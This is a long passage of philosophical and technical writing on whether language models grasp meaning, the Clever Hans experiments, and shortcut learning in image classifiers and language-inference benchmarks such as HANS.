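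Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model can learn the meaning of even "and" from text alone. They compare the model's use of the word to an AND-gate, a circuit component whose output is on only if both its inputs are on. A bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys follows the same pattern, and nobody thinks the vault has the concept of conjunction. The pattern counts as *and* only when it joins things that can be true or false, and they don't think a language model's sentences express anything true or false.

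This last step depends on their separate argument that the sentences mean nothing. If that argument fails, the vault gives no further reason to deny that a model means *and*. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more sympathetic to Piantadosi and Hill on this point, and think it plausible that a model that has learned the right pattern for "and" or "therefore" has the word's whole meaning.

The word "hamburger" is a harder case. Part of its role is in reasoning with other words, and a language model handles this well. It can infer that a vegetarian probably won't order a hamburger. But the word also guides what people do when they see or smell a hamburger, and a text-only model has nothing corresponding to that. A conceptual role theorist could reasonably say that the model has part of the concept. This fits the facts better than a flat yes or no, though Searle would insist that the model has no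 part of it.

### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if somebody produces it with the right intentions and beliefs. They claim that language models can't have these, so their outputs mean nothing.

They support the claim about intentions with the example of Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everybody else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, not her listeners or the object in the window. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. More generally, marks on paper could belong to any number of possible languages, and something about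 the speaker has to connect them with one.

Speakers don't need to be aware of this. A child who has no concept of a linguistic convention still means something by her words. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that a thought containing one of those concepts explains why she spoke.

They give several reasons why a language model can't have even such modest intentions. Software splits text into tokens that often aren't meaningful words. The same machinery can process proteins or "the brain activity of a fish", and it has no way to determine which it has been given. The model learns only to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens. It uses the same initial vector for the letters "bat" whether they mean the animal or the sports equipment, and one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share.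 If a name refers to the main source of the information about it, as one externalist theory says, a model that tells some Muhammad his credit score might be referring to Muhammad Ali.

The point about vectors is true only of the vector a token starts with, before the network adjusts it to suit the surrounding text. A model could therefore have something like Sita's two concepts of a bat.

Some of the other reasons would also count against people. The signals in your optic nerve aren't labelled as being about light, and our ancestors were selected for reproducing, not for having true beliefs about subways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that when Sita gives directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she consults her memories of the trains, whereas the model has only memories of sequences of tokens. Whether they are right about the model depends on what the network has learned, and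 the studies of colours and places suggest that it may learn more than which tokens go together.

Their argument seems stronger when they say that models vary too much. Sita may phrase her directions in many ways, but her belief about the trains limits what she will say. A model chooses each token partly at random, so it may send you to the right station on one run and the wrong one on the next. When that happens, it is hard to say that the model intended to tell you anything in particular.

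The claim that outputs need intentions behind them to have meaning is also open to doubt. When a recorded voice at a railway station announces that the 10:15 will leave from platform 2, software may have put the sentence together without anybody intending that particular message. Passengers still treat the announcement as meaningful, and as false if the train leaves from platform 3. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the announcement gets its meaning from the people who set up the system. But then a chatbot's output might get its meaning from the developers, who certainly intend it to be read as English.

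Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the words of someone who meant something by them, whereas a language model writes new sentences. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its members produced exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on either set would learn the same weights, so the weights can't be sensitive to what the texts mean.

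It is hard to imagine how these people, whose words mean something different from ours, could come to write the same texts. We put "umbrella" near "rain" because of what umbrellas are for. If the words meant other things, those things would have to be related in ways that produced the same patterns across the whole internet. If this did happen, it would show that a model's weights alone don't determine what its words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen already accept this, since they think a word's history determines its meaning.

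To explain why chatbots seem to make sense, Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like writing. We can read the trail only by pretending that somebody wrote it. They think we do the same with chatbots, and that we can learn a good deal that way. Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may reply that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view there is "no fact of the matter" about which kind of bat this refers to, though we do well to assume that it means the animal. Many readers will find this conclusion harder to believe than any of the premises. The chatbot's answer depends in detail on what people have written about bats, whereas the ant's trail would have looked the same if nobody had ever spoken English.

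### Cameras and arms

Many newer models also learn from pictures, and some control robots. These models seem to meet the robot reply's requirements, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

They imagine an implant called a "sensorigraph" that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Researchers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds from the seconds before. This network would tie words to sights, sounds and movements closely enough to satisfy Harnad. Yet it would be predicting recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model predicts other people's writing. It would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but its connection with the world would still be indirect. Anyone who denies that a language model's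 words refer to things because its connection is indirect must therefore deny it of this network too.

Existing image models have much less contact with the world than that. Developers can train one by giving it pictures and captions and having it predict which belong together. It may learn to put a photograph of a dog close to the word "dog", but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states represent more than patterns of pixels only if it also has the right learning history. Merely attaching a language model to a robot and having it translate "fetch the cup" into commands for a separate controller doesn't help either.

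Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a Brains Blog post named after their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss robots that run on "vision-language-action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models on images, language, and records of the robot's posture and movements. Some of a model's inner states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect. If a state that should track a cup is wrong, the gripper misses the cup. This tests the state much more directly than a rater's opinion does, and it makes these robots better candidates for reference, at least to the things they handle.

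A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it works. Engineers chose a thermostat's state because it carries information about the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the thermostat has a little content of its own, since they don't claim that content is enough for understanding. They also warn that a model's states may not be about what we would expect. Training keeps whatever helps, and a state that helps the robot pick up cups might track graspable edges rather than cups.

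Such a robot would meet much of what Harnad asked for in 1990, because it connects some words with things it can recognise and handle, and it can learn others by description. But in 2012 Harnad argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, suggested in 2016 that a robot might ground emotion as well as meaning if its body had to regulate itself in layers, somewhat as an animal's does. Training a robot to fetch cups does not require such a body.

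Searle would be as unimpressed by this as he was by the ticker tape, because a man could do the network's sums on the numbers from the camera without ever learning that there was a cup. He would be right that the sums alone don't make the numbers about a cup, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree. But they think the numbers are about the cup because of how the robot came to use them, and the man's ignorance of that history doesn't change this.

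## The Clever Hans experiments and the inference they support

Wilhelm von Osten had taught mathematics in a German secondary school, and he taught his horse, Hans, in much the same way. He stood a wooden pin on the ground, said "one" and lifted Hans's right forefoot for a single tap, then moved on to two pins and three. For addition, he hid some of the pins behind a cloth and said "and" as he raised it. He rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots. After four years, Hans could apparently add two fifths and a half by tapping nine, then ten, work out the day of the week for a given date, spell the German word for "parasol" by tapping each letter's position on a chart, and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

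Von Osten took no money for his daily exhibitions, and Hans also answered strangers when his master was away, which made fraud hard to believe. Pfungst lists the explanations people still offered, including signals from the owner's hat, his coat or the hand in his carrot pocket, and rays from the human brain. In September 1904 thirteen people, among them Stumpf, a zoo director and a circus manager, watched Hans over two days to see whether anyone was deliberately signalling to him. They reported that nobody was, and that they had also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf protested that the report had left open the possibility of unfamiliar signs.

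### Questions nobody could answer

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the controlled experiments that autumn, mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. Hans ignored most strangers, so Pfungst befriended him until the horse answered him as readily as he answered von Osten. Pfungst could then run most of the tests without von Osten.

In the first experiments, nobody present knew the right answer. Hans looked at a number card that no one else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, to rule out fatigue as the cause of the horse's failures.

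| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | all | none |

Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answers wasn't enough. When Pfungst asked about the calendar, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and it turned out that his groom, who was standing nearby, had known those four answers.

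Von Osten already had an explanation for such failures. He thought Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, and would lose respect for him and play pranks. Alternating the trials doesn't rule this out, because on von Osten's account Hans would misbehave in exactly the trials he failed.

The experiments with blinkers do answer it, because the questioner knew the right answer. When the blinkers kept Hans from seeing the questioner, 2 of 35 answers (6%) were right. When the questioner stepped forward into view, 89% of 56 were right, although Hans was still wearing the blinkers. In another 11 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 89% and 6%, the results with blinkers, as the scores when von Osten did and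 did not know the answer.

These blinkers were about 15 centimetres square. Von Osten had first supplied much smaller ones, and with those Hans got 24% right even when he supposedly couldn't see the questioner. In a further 39 trials, nobody could be sure what he had seen, and he got 72% right. Several observers mistakenly counted these doubtful trials as blind ones and concluded that Hans didn't need to see anybody. A test that only partly removes a cue can make the cue seem unnecessary.

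Pfungst also varied the distance between Hans and the questioner. Hans was reliable at up to three and a half metres, got about a third of the answers right between four and four and a half metres, and got none right beyond that. Von Osten asked most of the questions himself. He believed that Hans could hear words that a person only thought, and he was under the impression that the experiment was about hearing.

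### The questioner's head

Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a person would lean forward very slightly to look at the horse's hoof, and Hans would start tapping. Hans stopped when the person's head jerked upward, which happened when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst had been getting correct answers for some time before he noticed the movement, first in von Osten and then in himself.

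Pfungst reports that a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get the right answer, because the signal was the movement of the questioner's head. *Navigating Shortcuts*, a survey of machine learning research, repeats a common claim that Hans relied on facial expressions instead.

To test whether the questioners' movements made Hans stop or were reactions to his stopping, two observers with stopwatches timed the person and the horse separately. When Pfungst asked the questions, his head nearly always moved first. The timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were much harder to see.

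Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans stopped at 20. In the same way, he got 14 for the sum of 3 and 4. If he stooped to write a note, Hans began to tap without being asked anything. When he asked Hans where his head was, he could make the horse look at the ground, and when he asked where his legs were, he could make the horse look at the sky.

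Pfungst then played the horse's part himself in a laboratory at the University of Berlin. A person stood beside him and concentrated on a number, and Pfungst tapped with his hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. He tested 25 people, including children of five and six. None of them knew what he was looking for, and all but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, which seldom exceeded a millimetre. Pfungst could sometimes tell that a person had thought of 12 as 5 and 5 and 2. He also made the same mistakes as the horse, often stopping one tap too early or too late. Once he stopped at 3 when the number was 4, and the other person had independently noted feeling so tense that he could not get beyond 3.

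In a second experiment, 12 people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and Pfungst used tiny movements of their heads and eyes to guess the word correctly in 73% of 350 trials. He was using the horse's method, which required no arithmetic.

Pfungst doubted that von Osten had planned any of this. In his reconstruction, the pins, balls and words used in the lessons kept changing, and the only constant was that von Osten straightened up at the last tap. If Hans stopped at that moment, he got a carrot. Von Osten meant to reward counting but actually rewarded Hans for watching him, much as training can reward an image network for responding to grass. Von Osten might have discovered this by asking for something he had never taught, such as the cube root of 729, because Hans would presumably have tapped 9 anyway.

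### What the cue proves

The inference from these experiments has two premises:

1. Hans's correct answers are fully explained by his response to the questioner's movements.
2. A horse can respond to those movements without being able to calculate.
3. Therefore the correct answers are no evidence that Hans could calculate.

The conclusion follows because a result is evidence for an ability only if it is more likely when the ability is present than when it is absent. If a horse that watches its questioner's head would get 98% of its answers right whether or not it could count, a score of 98% gives no reason to think either that it can count or that it can't.

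The first premise is the hardest to establish. Critics who blamed the hat or the carrot pocket had identified cues that Hans *might* have used, but these explain his answers only if he did use them. Pfungst showed that Hans used the movement, since Hans's answers went wrong when Pfungst removed it and followed it when Pfungst changed it. The same distinction applies to machines. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for cases in which a model bases its decisions on an irrelevant correlation, so finding such a correlation in the training data does not show that the model has learned a shortcut.

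The inference also requires that the head movements fully explain Hans's success. If Hans had got 15 of the 31 secret sums right instead of 3, the head movements would have explained only some of his success, and arithmetic could have explained the rest.

The conclusion is also compatible with Hans being able to count. A pupil who copies his answers from a neighbour may know how to do the sums. Copying makes his answers worthless as evidence of what he knows, but it doesn't show that he knows nothing. To find out, a teacher would have to test him alone. Pfungst tested Hans without the cue, and his view that Hans could not count rests on Hans's failures in those tests as well as on the discovery of the cue. He adds that, as far as he could judge, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting. This is strong evidence but not proof, because Hans had spent years earning carrots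 by watching people and had little reason to try anything else.

Pfungst and Stumpf disagreed about what Hans's failure showed about other animals. Stumpf thought that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, this supported the old philosophical view that animals, at least up to the hoofed ones, are incapable of it. Pfungst was more careful. He noted that Hans was a domesticated animal who lived alone in a courtyard, and that a different teaching method might bring out more. He also thought nobody had yet suggested a suitable way to test whether animals have concepts. Pfungst seems to be right, because one horse's failure under a method that rewarded him for something other than conceptual thought is weak evidence about horses in general.

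Hans was skilled at reading people's posture. He could see movements that a professional circus manager had missed, and he could use them with about forty different people, although he was dependable with only a few. But there is no sign that he took the movements to express what anyone was thinking.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Stumpf had approached the case in the same spirit. Pfungst granted that one could interpret some animal behaviour as thinking, but asked whether one had to.

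Several simple explanations of Hans's performance were wrong, so the case does not confirm that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, although its history is often told as if it did and the canon is easily misread as making that claim. Some people thought von Osten was a fraud. Two people who wrote short books about the case thought Hans had memorised his answers, and one of them called him a four-legged computing machine. The correct explanation seemed rather unlikely at the time. Experts believed that horses had poor eyesight, and Stumpf admits he could not believe a horse would see movements that the circus manager missed. He had expected to find some sort of faint whispering through the nose.

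A mechanism that is lower on Morgan's scale can be more complicated than a higher one. Suppose Hans had kept giving the right totals, with nobody in sight, for pairs of numbers he had never heard before. One could still insist that he had memorised the totals, but he would have needed a separate memory for every pair, as in the impossible book of totals for Levesque's summation room. Addition would have been the better explanation, even though it is a higher faculty than memory.

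Following the canon makes people less likely to credit animals with too much, but more likely to credit them with too little. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful each mistake is. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. With that addition, the canon is sensible advice about where to look first. It gave Stumpf and Pfungst a reason to search for a signal, but they believed in the signal because the experiments had found one.

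### Is the Chinese Room the same trick?

Simon and Eisenstadt claim that close observation would expose Searle's room as a Clever Hans trick. One can test this by trying Pfungst's experiments on the room. If the people outside asked questions in Chinese that none of them could answer, the man's replies would be as good as before, because he has never relied on their knowledge. Blinkers that still let him read the symbols would make no difference, and neither would moving the people farther away, because he doesn't need to see them. Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, which rules out failure from the start. Pfungst could expose Hans only because a horse that watched heads would behave differently, under some conditions, from a horse that could count.

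In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a general point about tools for inspecting language models: a test can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output in it. In Searle's story, following the rules and understanding Chinese produce the same output in every possible test of conversation.

Taking away the rule book, as a defender of Simon and Eisenstadt might suggest, would not test the Chinese Room the way blinkers tested Hans. The man would fail at once, as Hans did, but von Osten claimed that the horse could calculate, and the blinkers left the horse whole. Removing the book would refute the claim that the man understands Chinese, but nobody makes that claim. According to the systems reply, the man and the book understand together, so removing the book would be like removing part of Hans's brain before testing his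 arithmetic.

Clever Hans resembles the Mechanical Turk more closely than he resembles Searle's room. The Turk, whose story Šekrst and Geld retell, was an eighteenth-century device that seemed to play chess but had a chess master hidden inside. Anyone who saw the chess master would have known where the good moves came from. Hans's answers also came from someone who knew them, the questioner. But a person who looks into Searle's room finds only a book and a man who knows no Chinese.

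Someone who knew Chinese presumably wrote the book, so one could say that the man borrows the author's understanding as Hans borrowed the questioner's. This fairly describes Block's machine, whose programmers wrote down every conversation in advance. It is less convincing if the book gives a method for answering questions its author never thought of, because then nobody had the answer before the man worked it out. Except by luck, Hans tapped out only answers that people around him already knew.

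Watching the man in the Chinese Room would show how he produces his answers, but Searle already describes this, and his critics accept the description. They disagree with him about whether such a process could amount to understanding.

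## Shortcut learning in image classifiers and language tests

Hans got carrots by watching von Osten instead of counting. A neural network can likewise learn to rely on any feature that reduces its error in training, including features its engineers never noticed.

Engineers normally shuffle their data, train a network on most of it and test the network on the rest. This exposes a network that has only memorised its training examples. But if an accident of how the data was collected predicts the label in the training examples, it also predicts the label in the test examples, so a network that relies on it still scores well.

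In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those in the real world. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of this kind, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to use position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures indicated that the network should use shape rather than position or size.

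Telling such rules apart requires an out-of-distribution test, in which the data differ from the training data in a known way. The rule about position fails when the shapes are moved, and the rule about white pixels fails when they are resized.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, although rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for smell. A shortcut is therefore not a sign of something peculiar to computers, and finding one in a network doesn't show that the network couldn't have learned the intended rule from other data.

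### A marker on the scan

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect a lung disease, using scans of 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 healthy people. The ward that treats the disease usually puts a small metal marker on its patients before a scan, and other wards usually don't, so the marker appears in 95% of the scans of ill people and 5% of the scans of healthy people. The disease also causes a lesion, but it is hard to see, and a rule based on it is right for only 90% of each group.

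A network that answers "ill" whenever it finds a marker gets 950 of the ill and 950 of the healthy right, which is 95%. A network that looks for lesions gets 90%. The hospital tests both on more of its own scans, gets the same figures and chooses the marker network. It then lends that network to a second hospital, where half of all patients wear a marker whether or not they are ill. There the marker network scores 50%, no better than chance, while the lesion network would still have scored 90%.

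If the marker and the lesion go wrong independently, they will conflict in about 280 of the 2,000 scans. The marker will be right in about 190 of those and the lesion in about 90, so the best policy at the first hospital is to follow the marker whenever they conflict. A network that had learned to detect lesions as well would therefore give the same answers as one that had learned only the marker, though with less confidence in the 280 cases, and it would fail just as badly at the second hospital.

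The first hospital could have discovered the problem from its own scans. Its 2,000 scans include 50 of ill people without a marker and 50 of healthy people with one. The marker rule gets all 100 of these wrong, and the lesion rule should get about 90 right. But nobody would think to test those scans separately without first suspecting the marker.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and could then make a reasonable guess based on how common pneumonia was there. A doctor might sensibly consider that rate too, but she already knows which hospital she works in and needs the network to assess the patient's lungs.

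### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that had gone unnoticed in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They examined two classifiers that recognised horses, cars, trains and other things in these photographs with excellent test scores. These were a deep neural network and a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image as a long list of numbers.

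To see what the scores depended on, the researchers used a method that passes the classifier's output, such as its score for "horse", back through the calculation one step at a time. Each unit gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. If one unit supplied 8 of the 10 points in a total and another supplied 2, the first gets four-fifths of the amount passed back. Every pixel in the photograph ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score. Colouring the pixels by their shares gives a heat map, or relevance map.

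The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of them. Presumably nobody had noticed this because ten thousand photographs are too many to look through one by one.

A heat map could be misleading, so the researchers also changed the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. The older classifier had correctly labelled a photograph of a Ferrari as a car, but it switched to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto the picture. Pfungst had tested Hans in much the same way, first hiding the questioner and then moving his own head on purpose.

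Studying heat maps individually is slow, and a single map may look fine because its photograph has no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a program to group similar maps, and the horse maps fell into four groups. The classifier had responded to a horse and rider in one group, to hurdles and other things found at riding events in another, and to the tag in the remaining two, since the tag sits in a different place in upright and wide pictures. The tag therefore explains only part of this classifier's success, while head movements explained nearly all of Hans's.

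The sorting also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked its maps by eye. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled in the edges of those that weren't. The filling was mostly plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane.

### Cues in the data and cues from the questioner

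Hans's cue was more widely useful than a source tag because it came from someone who knew the answer. By reading the questioner's head movements, Hans could be right about anything the questioner knew, including things nobody had taught him. The tag only happened to appear with horses in one collection of images, and it is useless for recognising horses anywhere else.

Hans and the horse classifier also need different tests. Hans failed when Pfungst made sure that nobody present knew the answer. The same precaution would not expose the classifier, which would still label tagged photographs correctly with nobody there. To expose it, researchers have to alter the photographs or collect new ones from a different source.

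This makes cues in data harder to rule out. Pfungst could show that Hans depended on other people's knowledge before he had any idea how it reached the horse, but a researcher must suspect a tag in a photograph before cutting it out. Photographs from a new source come closest to Pfungst's precaution because they may lack a cue that nobody has thought of, though they may also contain it.

### Sentences that share their words

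Cues in language can be harder to see than a tag. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The usual training set was MNLI, which has about 393,000 pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer in MNLI is usually "yes". They counted 2,158 pairs that fitted this rule and 261 that went against it. A system could therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

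To test whether systems did this, they wrote 30,000 new pairs and named the set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first. In half the pairs the answer is "yes", as when "The lawyer was advised by the actor" is followed by "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half it is "no", as when "The doctor was paid by the actor" is followed by "The doctor paid the actor". A system that relies on shared words will get the first half right and the second half wrong.

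McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four systems were nearly always right when the answer was "yes", but when it was "no" they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT failed every pair in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online averaged 76%, with about the same accuracy on "yes" and "no" pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

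A score near zero is more revealing here than a score near 50%, which a system would get by guessing. To get nearly every answer wrong, a system has to follow a rule that gives the wrong answer, as Hans did when Pfungst deliberately stayed bent over too long.

BERT did well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, such as choosing the right form of a verb, so the failure doesn't show that it lacked this ability. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had the information but that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it. In support, they found that adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, led most of the systems to do very well on HANS.

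They might only have learned the patterns the researchers had used to build the sentences. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some types of sentence out of the extra training and tested BERT on those. It handled some of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences where the answer was "yes". All the passives in the extra training had "no" as the answer, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering "no" to passives.

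### The word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised that BERT could apparently follow arguments. Its best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. In one test item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason given is that people can choose not to use it. The system has to pick the assumption that makes this a good argument, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. The first is correct, but choosing it for the right reason seems to require knowing something about search engines and monopolies.

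Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, leaving BERT with only the two assumptions. It still scored up to 71%. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker cues.

To fix this, they added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. A system that uses only the assumptions makes the same choice both times, so it is right once and wrong once. On this balanced set, BERT's best score was 53% and its average was 50%.

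Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The 71% alone wouldn't justify this, since it shows only that BERT could have got most of its score from cues in the assumptions. The fall to 50% is much better evidence that it did. But BERT had only 1,210 arguments to learn from, and noticing "not" improved its score on them, so the result is weak evidence of what it might have learned from better examples. BERT did beat chance when Niven and Kao included reversed claims in the training, though they attributed this to another cue, in how claims and assumptions were paired.

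### Later language models

Later models are far larger than BERT, and they can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, gave HANS and four other inference tests to six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did rather badly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The researchers found almost no text from HANS in the training data they checked, so memorised answers probably don't explain the improvement. On another test, written to make the best models fail, even the largest model scored no more than 70%.

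Size alone doesn't seem to prevent shortcut learning, however. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a much smaller relative of BERT, after both had trained on MNLI. In their own experiments, they gave models up to eight examples of turning a statement into a question. The examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule that moves the first one. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the question should begin with "haven't", not "have".

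Most of the models did well on sentences like the examples, but their scores varied widely on sentences like the one about zebras, where the shortcut fails. Models that had trained on more computer code tended to do better. Showing the models how to reason step by step often improved their answers only for the familiar kind of sentence, and sometimes made their answers to the new kind worse. All these models are now old, so we can't infer from their scores how current models would do.

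### Shortcuts without labels

In the photographs and the inference tests, the shortcuts arose because a cue was correlated with a label. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that shortcuts also arise when the training data have no labels for the task. This matters because many developers now take a foundation model, which somebody else has trained on a large amount of general data, and use its vectors as the input to a small classifier.

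Their medical example is a classifier for COVID-19, built on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained on medical images and their captions. The X-rays came from two collections. A large, older one from the US National Institutes of Health contained no COVID cases, and a smaller one from GitHub contained patients with and without the disease. The classifier scored 88.6% overall, with the ill and the healthy weighted equally. It was right about every X-ray from the older collection but scored 75.2% on the GitHub X-rays, where it reported COVID in 10 of the 25 patients who didn't have it (40%). With so few patients, the true rate is uncertain, but a classifier with an error rate even close to this would be of little use in a clinic.

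Kauffmann and colleagues traced the problem to PubMedCLIP. They used a version of the heat-map method that explains why two images have similar vectors, and found that the model gave pairs of COVID X-rays similar vectors because both images had letters printed on them. Models of this type learn by matching pictures to captions, and writing in a picture helps greatly with this. But relying on the letters made it hard to separate patients with COVID from patients without it in the GitHub collection.

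The ordinary CLIP model had the same weakness. A classifier built on it sorted trucks into eight types with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. The logos had little effect on a network trained on labelled pictures, whose accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. Here the shortcut came more from how CLIP was trained than from any link between logos and types of truck.

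Another program spotted faulty products by comparing each new picture with pictures of flawless ones. It missed 4% of the faults at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures. The program had been relying partly on fine graininess, which the better method smoothed away. Blurring the pictures slightly before the comparison largely fixed the problem. The journal version of the study, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), calls such effects "widespread", though its evidence comes from images, not language models.

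### Diagnosis from silence

Medical recordings of speech can contain cues unrelated to speech. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that a program could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same effect in five other sets. They trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on only the parts without speech. The scores below are for classifiers using sound features from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. They range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

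| Recordings | What the classifier had to detect | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma could not test diagnosis and used the classifier to identify the recording site instead. It did this better from silence than from speech, which shows that background sound can identify a place. If patients and healthy volunteers record in different rooms, a classifier can tell the two groups apart by the sound of the room.

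The other results are less clear than they look. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so its test group had about three people. Roughly three-quarters of the people in DAIC-WOZ aren't depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so 0.74 is unimpressive with or without speech. In MDVR-KCL, removing the speech lowered the score a lot, as it should if the classifier was using speech. Jouaiti and Ma claim only that the silences contain useful cues, not that these cues account for all of a classifier's success on full recordings. Testing the stronger claim would require removing the background sound. They tried filtering out noise, but this raised some scores and lowered others.

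### Finding and repairing shortcuts

Most researchers in medical imaging don't look for shortcuts, or at least don't report looking, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues that covered 173 papers. Those who find one can try to remove it in several ways, which the invented hospital can illustrate.

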